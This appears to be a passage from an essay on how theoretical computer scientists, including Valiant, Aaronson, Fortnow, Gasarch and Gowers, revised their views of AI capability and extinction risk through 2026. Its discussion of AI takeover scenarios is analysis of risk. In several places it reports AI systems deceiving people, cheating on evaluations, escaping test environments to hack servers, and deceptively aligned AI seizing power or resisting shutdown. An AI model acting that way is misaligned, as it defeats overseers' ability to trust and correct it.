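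This is a fair complaint about growth models like Bostrom's, in which intelligence is a single quantity that can double. But the risk argument doesn't need the word "intelligence", because we can ask instead whether machines will be better than people at programming, persuasion and scientific research. Educability may even strengthen the argument. If people dominate other animals because they can learn from one another's discoveries, a machine that could pass on everything it learned to a million copies would have a much greater advantage of the same kind.

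Valiant also told *Quanta Magazine* in January 2016 that intelligence consists of mechanical processes that people can eventually understand. He expected people to understand intelligent machines the way they understand the physics of explosives, well enough to prevent most unintended damage. He was not convinced that AI was fundamentally different from other powerful technologies.

Valiant's own work suggests a problem with this comparison. As he explained to Carroll, his 2013 book, *Probably Approximately Correct*, distinguishes "theoryful" tasks from "theoryless" ones. Physics is theoryful, because people know the rules and can derive predictions from them. Writing a flowing sentence is theoryless, because people can do it well without knowing how to state the rules, and Valiant thought the same was true of ChatGPT. Explosives therefore fall on the theoryful side of his distinction, and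 language models on the theoryless side.

The theory that gave the 2013 book its title makes the difference precise. Suppose a program receives randomly drawn, correctly labelled examples, such as pictures marked "elephant" or "not elephant", and has to find a rule for labelling new pictures from the same source. Valiant's definition allows the rule to be wrong on a small fraction ε of new examples. It also allows a small probability δ that the training examples are so unrepresentative that the rule does worse than that. The program must run in polynomial time, and the time may grow only polynomially as ε and δ shrink.

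If the program chooses from N possible rules, one of which is exactly right, and picks any rule that fits all its examples, the following number of examples is enough:

m = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Suppose that each rule takes 1,000 bits to write down, so that N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and that ε and δ are both 1%. The formula then gives about 70,000 examples. Reducing ε to 0.1% raises this to about 700,000. A rule with that error rate could still make about 1,000 mistakes a day if people used it a million times a day, and the theorem doesn't show which decisions would be wrong.

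Valiant drew this conclusion himself. He told Carroll that the promise is good on average but "very weak" in any single case, so people should be very careful about using AI where safety is critical. He also expected each further reduction in errors to take more effort than the last.

The theorem also covers only new examples from the same source as the training examples. Real opportunities to seize power might never occur in training, or might make up only one in a billion examples. An AI could behave badly at every such opportunity and still have an excellent average score. Christiano's deceptively aligned AI would behave this way, and more ordinary training examples would not rule it out.

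Valiant was sceptical about how much language models could do. He told Carroll in 2024 that they were very good at predicting the next token, which is what developers train them to do, and that nobody had proved they could reason. This doubt was reasonable then but is very hard to maintain now. Valiant defined the classes VP and VNP in 1979 and conjectured that they differ, and AI systems proved that conjecture in November 2026.

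Lenore and Manuel Blum, two other senior theorists, argued in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024) that conscious AI is bound to come. They described a formal machine model, inspired by Turing's work and by a psychological theory that compares consciousness to a theatre, and argued that engineers could build such a machine. If they are right, one objection to premise 1 fails, because consciousness would not set people apart from machines. Their argument does not show whether such a machine would be dangerous, since consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI to be dangerous.

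### Who signed the open letters

Public statements about AI risk provide names to count. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), a letter with 31,810 signatures, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023) called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

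The third statement, released in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. It has more than 134,000 signatures, but members of the public could sign, so the total is almost no evidence of what theorists think.

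At least five winners of major prizes who work in or close to theory signed one or both of the 2023 statements. The prizes are the Turing Award, for computing in general; the Gödel Prize, for outstanding papers in theory; and the Knuth Prize, for a theorist's contributions over a career.

| Signatory | Prize | Known for | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshe Vardi | Gödel 2000, Knuth 2021 | Logic and program verification | Both |
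| Joseph Sifakis | Turing 2007 | Program verification | Both |
| Adam Smith | Gödel 2017 | Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting personal data | Pause letter |
| Yossi Matias | Gödel 2005 | Algorithms for data too large to store | Extinction statement |
| Martin Hellman | Turing 2015 | Public-key cryptography | Extinction statement |

At least three theoretical computer scientists signed the pause letter and at least four signed the extinction statement. Five people signed one or both, or three without Hellman and Sifakis, who are borderline cases. Matias signed as a vice-president of Google, so he was also an industry signatory.

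The names for the pause letter come from an early copy, Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), which may include false names. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers said that someone had maliciously added false names before the official release, and that they had since improved their checks. Vardi and Sifakis also signed the second statement, so a mistake about them is unlikely.

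The early copy of the pause letter also lists the logician Yuri Gurevich and the computability theorist Cristian Calude as signatories. Calude signed the extinction statement too, as did Aaronson, Christiano and Adam Tauman Kalai, a learning theorist who later worked at OpenAI and cofounded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence. The total would be larger if it included people on the border between theory and machine learning, such as Elad Hazan and Shai Shalev-Shwartz. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* named three Turing Award winners among the signatories: Hellman and the machine learning researchers Hinton and Bengio.

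### What a signature means

People with very different estimates of the danger signed the extinction statement. Aaronson put the risk at about 2%, while Yudkowsky thought extinction almost certain. Both could sign because they agreed that the risk deserved more attention, and the statement included no probability or policy proposal.

The pause letter made a definite request but gave several reasons for it. It mentioned propaganda and job losses as well as machines that might replace people, and it also called for watermarks on AI-generated content, independent audits and liability for harm. Vardi could have signed because of his concern about work, and Smith because of an interest in regulating how companies use data. The organisers said that not every signatory agreed with them completely.

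Readers also cannot infer someone's views from a missing signature. Bill Gates declined to sign the pause letter because he did not think asking one group to pause would solve the problem, but he signed the extinction statement. Yudkowsky did not sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. Other people may never have seen the letters, or may avoid petitions on principle. If 40 researchers in a field of 2,000 sign a statement, the share who agree with it could be anywhere from about 2% to 100%.

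### What surveys can show

A survey can be more informative than a petition because it also records the opinions of people who are not worried. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey of this kind in 2023 and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 2,778 respondents had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5%. Some theorists publish in those places and may have taken part, but the researchers did not recruit from STOC or FOCS, the two main theory conferences, so the median for theorists may be different.

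Compared with machine learning researchers, theorists have more practice at reasoning about worst cases and clever opponents, but less experience of how AI systems behave. Many of them also have less money at stake in AI's success. Some of these differences could plausibly make theorists more worried and others less, so nobody can tell from them which group is more worried.

A useful survey would go to everyone who had recently published at STOC or FOCS and have a separate question for each of the five premises, since someone may expect superintelligence without expecting it to be hostile. With 400 answers from a random sample, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, but uneven participation could cause a much larger error. Only 15% of invitees replied to the survey by Grace and colleagues. At that response rate, if 60% of respondents and 30% of nonrespondents were worried,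 the new survey's result would be 60% when the true figure was about 35%.

The date of the survey would matter too. Yao's warnings, Valiant's interviews and all three open letters came before the AI proofs of autumn 2026, so even people who clearly stated their opinions may have changed their minds.

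## Who changed their minds, and what changed them?

Several theorists have revised their views on AI in print, but not all about the same thing. How soon AI will arrive, how capable it will be and how dangerous it is are separate questions, so someone who used to expect superhuman AI in 2300 and now expects it in 2030 may still think it will be harmless.

A theorist's view of how soon superhuman AI will arrive affects their estimate of the overall risk. Suppose a theorist gives a 30% chance of superhuman AI within twenty years and a 10% chance that such an AI would cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is then 3%. If new results raise the first figure to 90%, the overall risk rises to 9%, even though the theorist has learned nothing new about whether people can control such a machine.

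### Aaronson's views from 2017 to 2025

Aaronson's change of mind is the best documented, because he has blogged about the subject since 2008, when he guessed that human-level AI was centuries or millennia away. He wrote in *Quickies*, a December 2017 post, that his views on AI risk had "evolved". Ten years earlier, it had been far from obvious that known methods such as deep learning would work so well on so many problems with just faster computers and more data. By 2017, a program had learned to beat every human at Go without studying human games, and many of the AI researchers he trusted most had started to think that they should perhaps worry.

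He no longer had a forecast and said he did not know how many human abilities a few more orders of magnitude of processing power might reproduce. His view of the danger changed less. He still thought authoritarianism, climate change and nuclear war were more urgent, although he no longer ranked AI "too far behind" them. He mildly favoured superintelligence arriving sooner, because human stupidity had "already been given its chance".

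In the same post, Aaronson rejected the AI researcher François Chollet's argument that an intelligence explosion was impossible. Chollet had relied partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no search method beats any other on random problems. If someone hides a prize at random in one of 1,000 boxes, every order of opening them takes 500.5 tries on average. Aaronson called the theorem trivial and did not think it showed anything useful about the limits of AI. Real problems are rarely random, and someone who has lost their keys does better by starting with the places they usually leave them. He added that Chollet had not come close to meeting computer science's standard for proving something impossible. Aaronson's training as a theorist helped him reject this weak proof but did not help him predict when AI would arrive.

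In May 2025, after reading a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson went further in a post of the same name. He recalled that in about 2008 he had agreed with most of his computer science colleagues that Yudkowsky's worries were "comically premature". He now called the abilities of systems such as ChatGPT and AlphaFold the greatest scientific surprise of his lifetime. He also cited evidence of danger, which he had not done in 2017: AI systems had lied to people in pursuit of a goal and cheated on their own evaluations, and companies racing one another had dropped their earlier safety commitments, all of which Yudkowsky had warned about.

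Aaronson concluded that governments should be more cautious about AI and that citizens should pressure any that refused. But he was still much less confident of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares. He doubted that an AI's goals would be independent of its abilities in the way their argument requires. He also thought they had overlooked practical bottlenecks in a scenario where an AI builds robot factories and then releases tiny self-copying machines that consume the Earth's surface within days.

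Even with hindsight, Aaronson defended one of his objections from 2008, when he had asked what Yudkowsky's supporters wanted him to do about the problem. A commenter had argued that people who started thinking about alignment ten years early achieved nothing significant, because most useful work requires an actual AI to study. Aaronson agreed, and added that Yudkowsky's warnings may have sped up the race by helping to inspire the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. By 2025, however, people worried about AI were asking for straightforward things, such as safety regulation and more alignment research, so he had a reason to drop the objection without thinking it had been a mistake.

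### Aaronson in 2026

In February 2026, Aaronson (2026) told a group of MIT students that many of his friends were terrified of what AI might lead to within 5, 10 or 20 years, and were "probably correct to be terrified". One possibility was that superintelligences would treat people as people treated the dodo. The students had asked for an optimistic vision of 2050, so he also described a single superintelligence with human values, which would meet everyone's material needs and stop people from harming one another or building a bad AI that could overthrow it. He said he would accept this future "in a heartbeat", given the realistic alternatives.

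The AI in this vision would permanently hold much the same power as the worldwide surveillance AI he warned against in 2022. He was answering a request for optimism rather than proposing a policy, but he seems to have become more willing to consider handing control to an AI.

Politics prompted the next change. After Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for killing without a human decision or for mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and threatened to commandeer its technology. Aaronson (2026) recalled that 15 or 20 years earlier, Yudkowsky and others had told him the military might seize a powerful AI, and he had replied that they read too much science fiction. In March he said everyone should "retire forever" the objection that a scenario sounds like a science-fiction plot.

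He was right to drop it, since resembling a film makes an event neither less nor more likely. In this case, though, people were trying to take control of an AI. Later that month, Aaronson (2026) reviewed the documentary *The AI Doc* and endorsed its message that technology leaders could not escape their race by themselves, so voters should demand that politicians act.

By August, Aaronson clearly distinguished what AI could do from how dangerous it was. He doubted that this was "literally our last year alive", but thought it was plainly the last year of research in mathematics and theoretical computer science as people had known it. He noted that AI systems were breaking out of their test environments and hacking into servers to steal data, but said that so far they had done this only to cheat on tests people had given them, "not for any strange goals of their own devising".

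On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The 166-page proof showed that the equations of fluid flow can break down, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The computing alone cost at least $15 million. A week later, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson wrote that the singularity "has already started" but was very unevenly distributed. He did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

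Aaronson also wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation in their lifetimes, and that he himself had been wrong. He did not fully agree with Yudkowsky, who predicts that superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone. Aaronson still saw "enormous uncertainty" about what would happen, and he gave no new figure to replace his 2023 estimate of about a 2% chance that AI would play a central role in human extinction.

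Besides Navier–Stokes, Aaronson's evidence included a series of results in quantum complexity theory, his own subject, to which AI had contributed. One was on a problem he had studied in 2009. The case grew stronger on 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems. One of them nearly settled a question he had cared about since 1998, about how many times an algorithm has to look at its input. It showed that for some yes-or-no problems, an ordinary algorithm that makes random choices needs nearly the fourth power of the number of looks a quantum computer needs. If the quantum computer needs 100 looks, the ordinary algorithm needs close to 100 million, ignoring constant factors.

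In November an AI system proved a conjecture that Scott Aaronson had proposed with Andris Ambainis. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the input than ordinary computers need. Aaronson had already changed his mind by then, so the proof confirmed his new view but did not cause it.

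### Did Aaronson answer his old arguments?

Aaronson described his position as the sceptical one of 2006, updated for the reality of late 2026. As he remembers it, he and his colleagues used to say that a superintelligence would not burst out of a hacker's basement. There would be warnings first, such as AI agents escaping containment and conspiring to hack websites, or AI solving Millennium problems, and people could panic then. Both had now happened, so he thought honesty required him to update his view.

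He remembers his old position as tidier than it was. Of his main reasons in 2008, only the claim that AI had a very long way to go was a forecast, and it was wrong. The others were largely reasons for him to do something else, and the news from 2026 doesn't show whether they were good at the time.

Aaronson's April 2023 interview is better evidence that he set a test in advance. He said the warning signs would include an AI deceiving for its own purposes and an AI solving problems such as the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic proved a generalised version of that hypothesis in November 2026, as he noted, so AI has passed the mathematical test. It had not clearly met the deception condition when he wrote in August, because he thought the escaped systems were still pursuing goals that people had given them.

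Mostly, then, the news changed his mind before he had answered his own arguments. In 2025 he wished he had not needed "empirical reality" to persuade him, and in September 2026 he was still asking why he had been wrong. Changing one's mind in response to evidence is reasonable. But the September essay doesn't return to his doubts about goals and bottlenecks, which bear most directly on premises 4 and 5, so it offers little to resolve them for a sceptic who shares them.

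### New views of ability without new views of extinction

Other theorists changed their opinion of what AI could do without saying whether they now feared it more. Gasarch had to revise his forecasts several times in 2026. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Gasarch suggested that such results might be rare, because the problem was interesting but needed only a counterexample and known mathematics. On 1 September he told Fortnow that he would write about AI and mathematics once AI had solved a Millennium problem, and both expected a wait. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result a week later. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Gasarch (2026) conceded that his suggestion from May "did not age well".

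The October release surprised Gasarch again. He recalled that in January he had thought a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was 10 to 20 years away. He was more impressed by OpenAI's proof of a conjecture by Erdős and Paul Turán, which says that any set of positive whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity contains evenly spaced sequences of every length, like 5, 11, 17, 23, 29 among the primes. Mathematicians had proved this for sequences of three numbers in 2020. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026), Gasarch wrote that he had thought people might prove it for four numbers but that anything longer was out of reach.

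Another result concerned how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. OpenAI raised the known minimum from five to six. Gasarch first assumed that its system had found a larger version of the network of points behind the earlier bound, but it had used an entirely different approach. Even so, he wrote a week later that current language models probably could not come up with new ideas, though they might help to design something that could. He deliberately left the future of humanity out of his discussion of the results.

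Fortnow's opinion of AI's ability changed at least as much. He wrote in *Our Days Are Numbered* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2025), in January 2025, that AI had played only minor roles in developing new ideas for theorems. He expected it to eventually find critical steps in publishable proofs, but thought the best mathematicians would "do fine" because they could find proofs that AI could not. After the October 2026 release, he wrote that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

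He also mentioned some limits. OpenAI's system had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, which means it must have tried more than 3,700. None of the results brought anyone closer to settling P versus NP, which Fortnow still called "far out of reach for man or machine" in November. Neither post discusses whether AI might kill people.

Donald Knuth, who founded the mathematical analysis of algorithms, also revised his view of AI's ability. In 2023 he tried ChatGPT and decided to leave research on such systems to others. In early 2026, in his note *Claude's Cycles*, he reported that Anthropic's Claude had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. The task was to divide the one-way links of a certain kind of network into three closed tours that each visit every point once. Claude found a method for networks built from any odd number, and Knuth proved that it worked.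 He wrote that he would have to revise his opinions of generative AI "one of these days". He was celebrating a piece of mathematics, so the note is not evidence that he became more worried about extinction.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. She had always believed the conjecture, so OpenAI's paper did not change her mind about whether it was true. In texts that Aaronson published, she first reacted to how strange the proof was. She thought it read like the work of someone on psychedelics, and she needed OpenAI's Astra model to piece together basic claims scattered through the paper.

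Proofs in this area usually encode each variable's value so that errors are easy to detect. The standard "long code" records the answer to every yes-or-no question about the value, so a variable with ten possible values needs 1,024 bits. OpenAI's proof used a new recursive code that Moshkovitz called "alien craziness", and she still suspected that a more natural proof existed. She could also imagine a "heavenly" future for mathematicians with creative ideas, which AI could help them check and carry out. Her texts are about the future of research, and someone could share her alarm and her hope without expecting AI to threaten anyone's life.

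### Theorists who were not persuaded

Fortnow had already argued against the extinction argument in Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He argued that a computer has no desires and only follows instructions. He thought this was easy to forget because it is hard to understand what a program does even when each instruction is simple, as Rice's theorem and the difficulty of proving P ≠ NP both show. But he thought it was a mistake to treat behaviour nobody understands as evidence of desires, and he attributed an AI's apparent goals to its training. He was more worried that people would misuse AI or trust it too much.

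Commenters asked whether human brains do anything other than compute, and if they don't, why people can have desires and machines can't. The risk argument can also be made without the word "want". A chess program only follows instructions, but it will still trap an opponent's queen. If training produced a system that reliably gathered resources and prevented people from switching it off, it would endanger them whether or not it wanted anything. Fortnow's best reply is that developers can change behaviour that comes from training. That may be true, but only if they can notice the behaviour and know how to remove it, which is the problem of alignment.

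Omer Reingold, a theorist at Stanford, objected to the forecasts for a different reason. In *A Subversive Message of Hope*, Reingold (2026) wrote that he could not predict how far machines would go and had no list of things that people would always do better. He shared many of the common fears. But he thought people gave up some of their power when they described humanity's fate as a predictable consequence of the next breakthrough, because they were imagining radical change in the machines and none in society.

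This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats extinction as inevitable, and it applies equally to promises of utopia. It doesn't show that the danger is small, since institutions can also adapt too slowly. Reingold's position is compatible with most of Aaronson's, because Aaronson wants governments to change course and so must believe they can. Similarly, Barak expected human-level AI within a few years but still thought a sudden takeover was implausible.

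### Do theorems show that AI is dangerous?

Some mathematicians have given a wider warning about AI based on what they saw in their own field. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the risk to humanity's existence. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explained that the public often suspects AI companies of hype, but that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is improving. This is a good answer to the charge of hype, because an expert can judge whether a conjecture was hard, and a computer can check the proof, without trusting a company's advertising.

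Proofs are much weaker evidence about danger. In mathematics, a system can fail thousands of times in private and researchers can publish only its successes, so solving fewer than 10% of its problems is still a major achievement. An AI trying to take power would face opponents, and a few failed attempts might be enough to expose it. We also can't learn a system's goals from a proof it found. Mathematical results therefore support premises 1 and 2, about what AI can do, much more than premises 4 and 5. The escapes from test environments that Aaronson mentioned are better evidence for premise 4, because the systems did things their developers had not intended.

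In July 2026, just after winning a Fields Medal, the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes his prediction that AI would "very shortly" become "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do. According to Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, Tsimerman saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed and was also very worried that AI could kill everyone.

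Gowers began to take extinction seriously for reasons that had little to do with any particular theorem. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that he had long worried more about climate change and had avoided the subject of AI partly because he feared what it might oblige him to do. He compared this to never reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after someone told him it would make him a vegetarian. Then Tsimerman invited him to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Gowers accepted because the stakes were high, intelligent people disagreed with him, and he did not know how worried he ought to be. He reasoned that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by even 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. Nobody knows whether they can reduce the risk by that much.

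In January 2025 Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. His main argument then, much like Fortnow's, was that an AI would need to have wants in order to want to kill everyone, and he questioned whether it did. By October 2026 he regarded his old objections as "layer-1" arguments, the ones that occur to people first and already have standard replies. He read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within a day and found it better than he had expected. He did not settle on a probability, and said he was far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

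Gowers and Aaronson reached a similar level of concern in different ways. Aaronson had known the arguments for almost twenty years and changed his mind when events made them harder to dismiss. Gowers, who had largely avoided the arguments, changed his mind when he started to study them.

| Person | Earlier claim | Later claim | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, on timing | Human-level AI is probably centuries or millennia away (2008) | The singularity "has already started" (September 2026) | AI agents escaped containment, and AI solved Navier–Stokes and many other open problems |
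| Aaronson, on danger | Worries about AI are premature (2008, as he recalled in 2025) | Governments should be more cautious (May 2025) | AI systems lied and cheated, companies raced one another, and the book made a clear case |
| Gasarch, on ability | A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is 10–20 years away (January 2026, as he recalled in October) | AI has proved it, along with conjectures he never expected to see settled (October 2026) | OpenAI's October release |
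| Fortnow, on ability | The best mathematicians can find proofs that AI can't (January 2025) | AI may have achieved more in a day than the field had in three decades (October 2026) | OpenAI's October release |
| Knuth, on ability | Research on systems like ChatGPT is best left to others (2023) | He will have to revise his opinion of generative AI (2026) | Claude solved a problem he had worked on for weeks |
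| Christiano, on danger | AI will take off fairly gradually and people will make it safe (as *Semafor* described his longstanding view) | There is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (November 2026) | Training rewards high scores rather than real help |
| Gowers, a mathematician, on danger | AI would need wants to kill everyone, and may not have any (January 2025) | The risk deserves serious thought, but its size is unknown (October 2026) | The stakes are high, intelligent people disagreed with him, and his old objections have standard replies |
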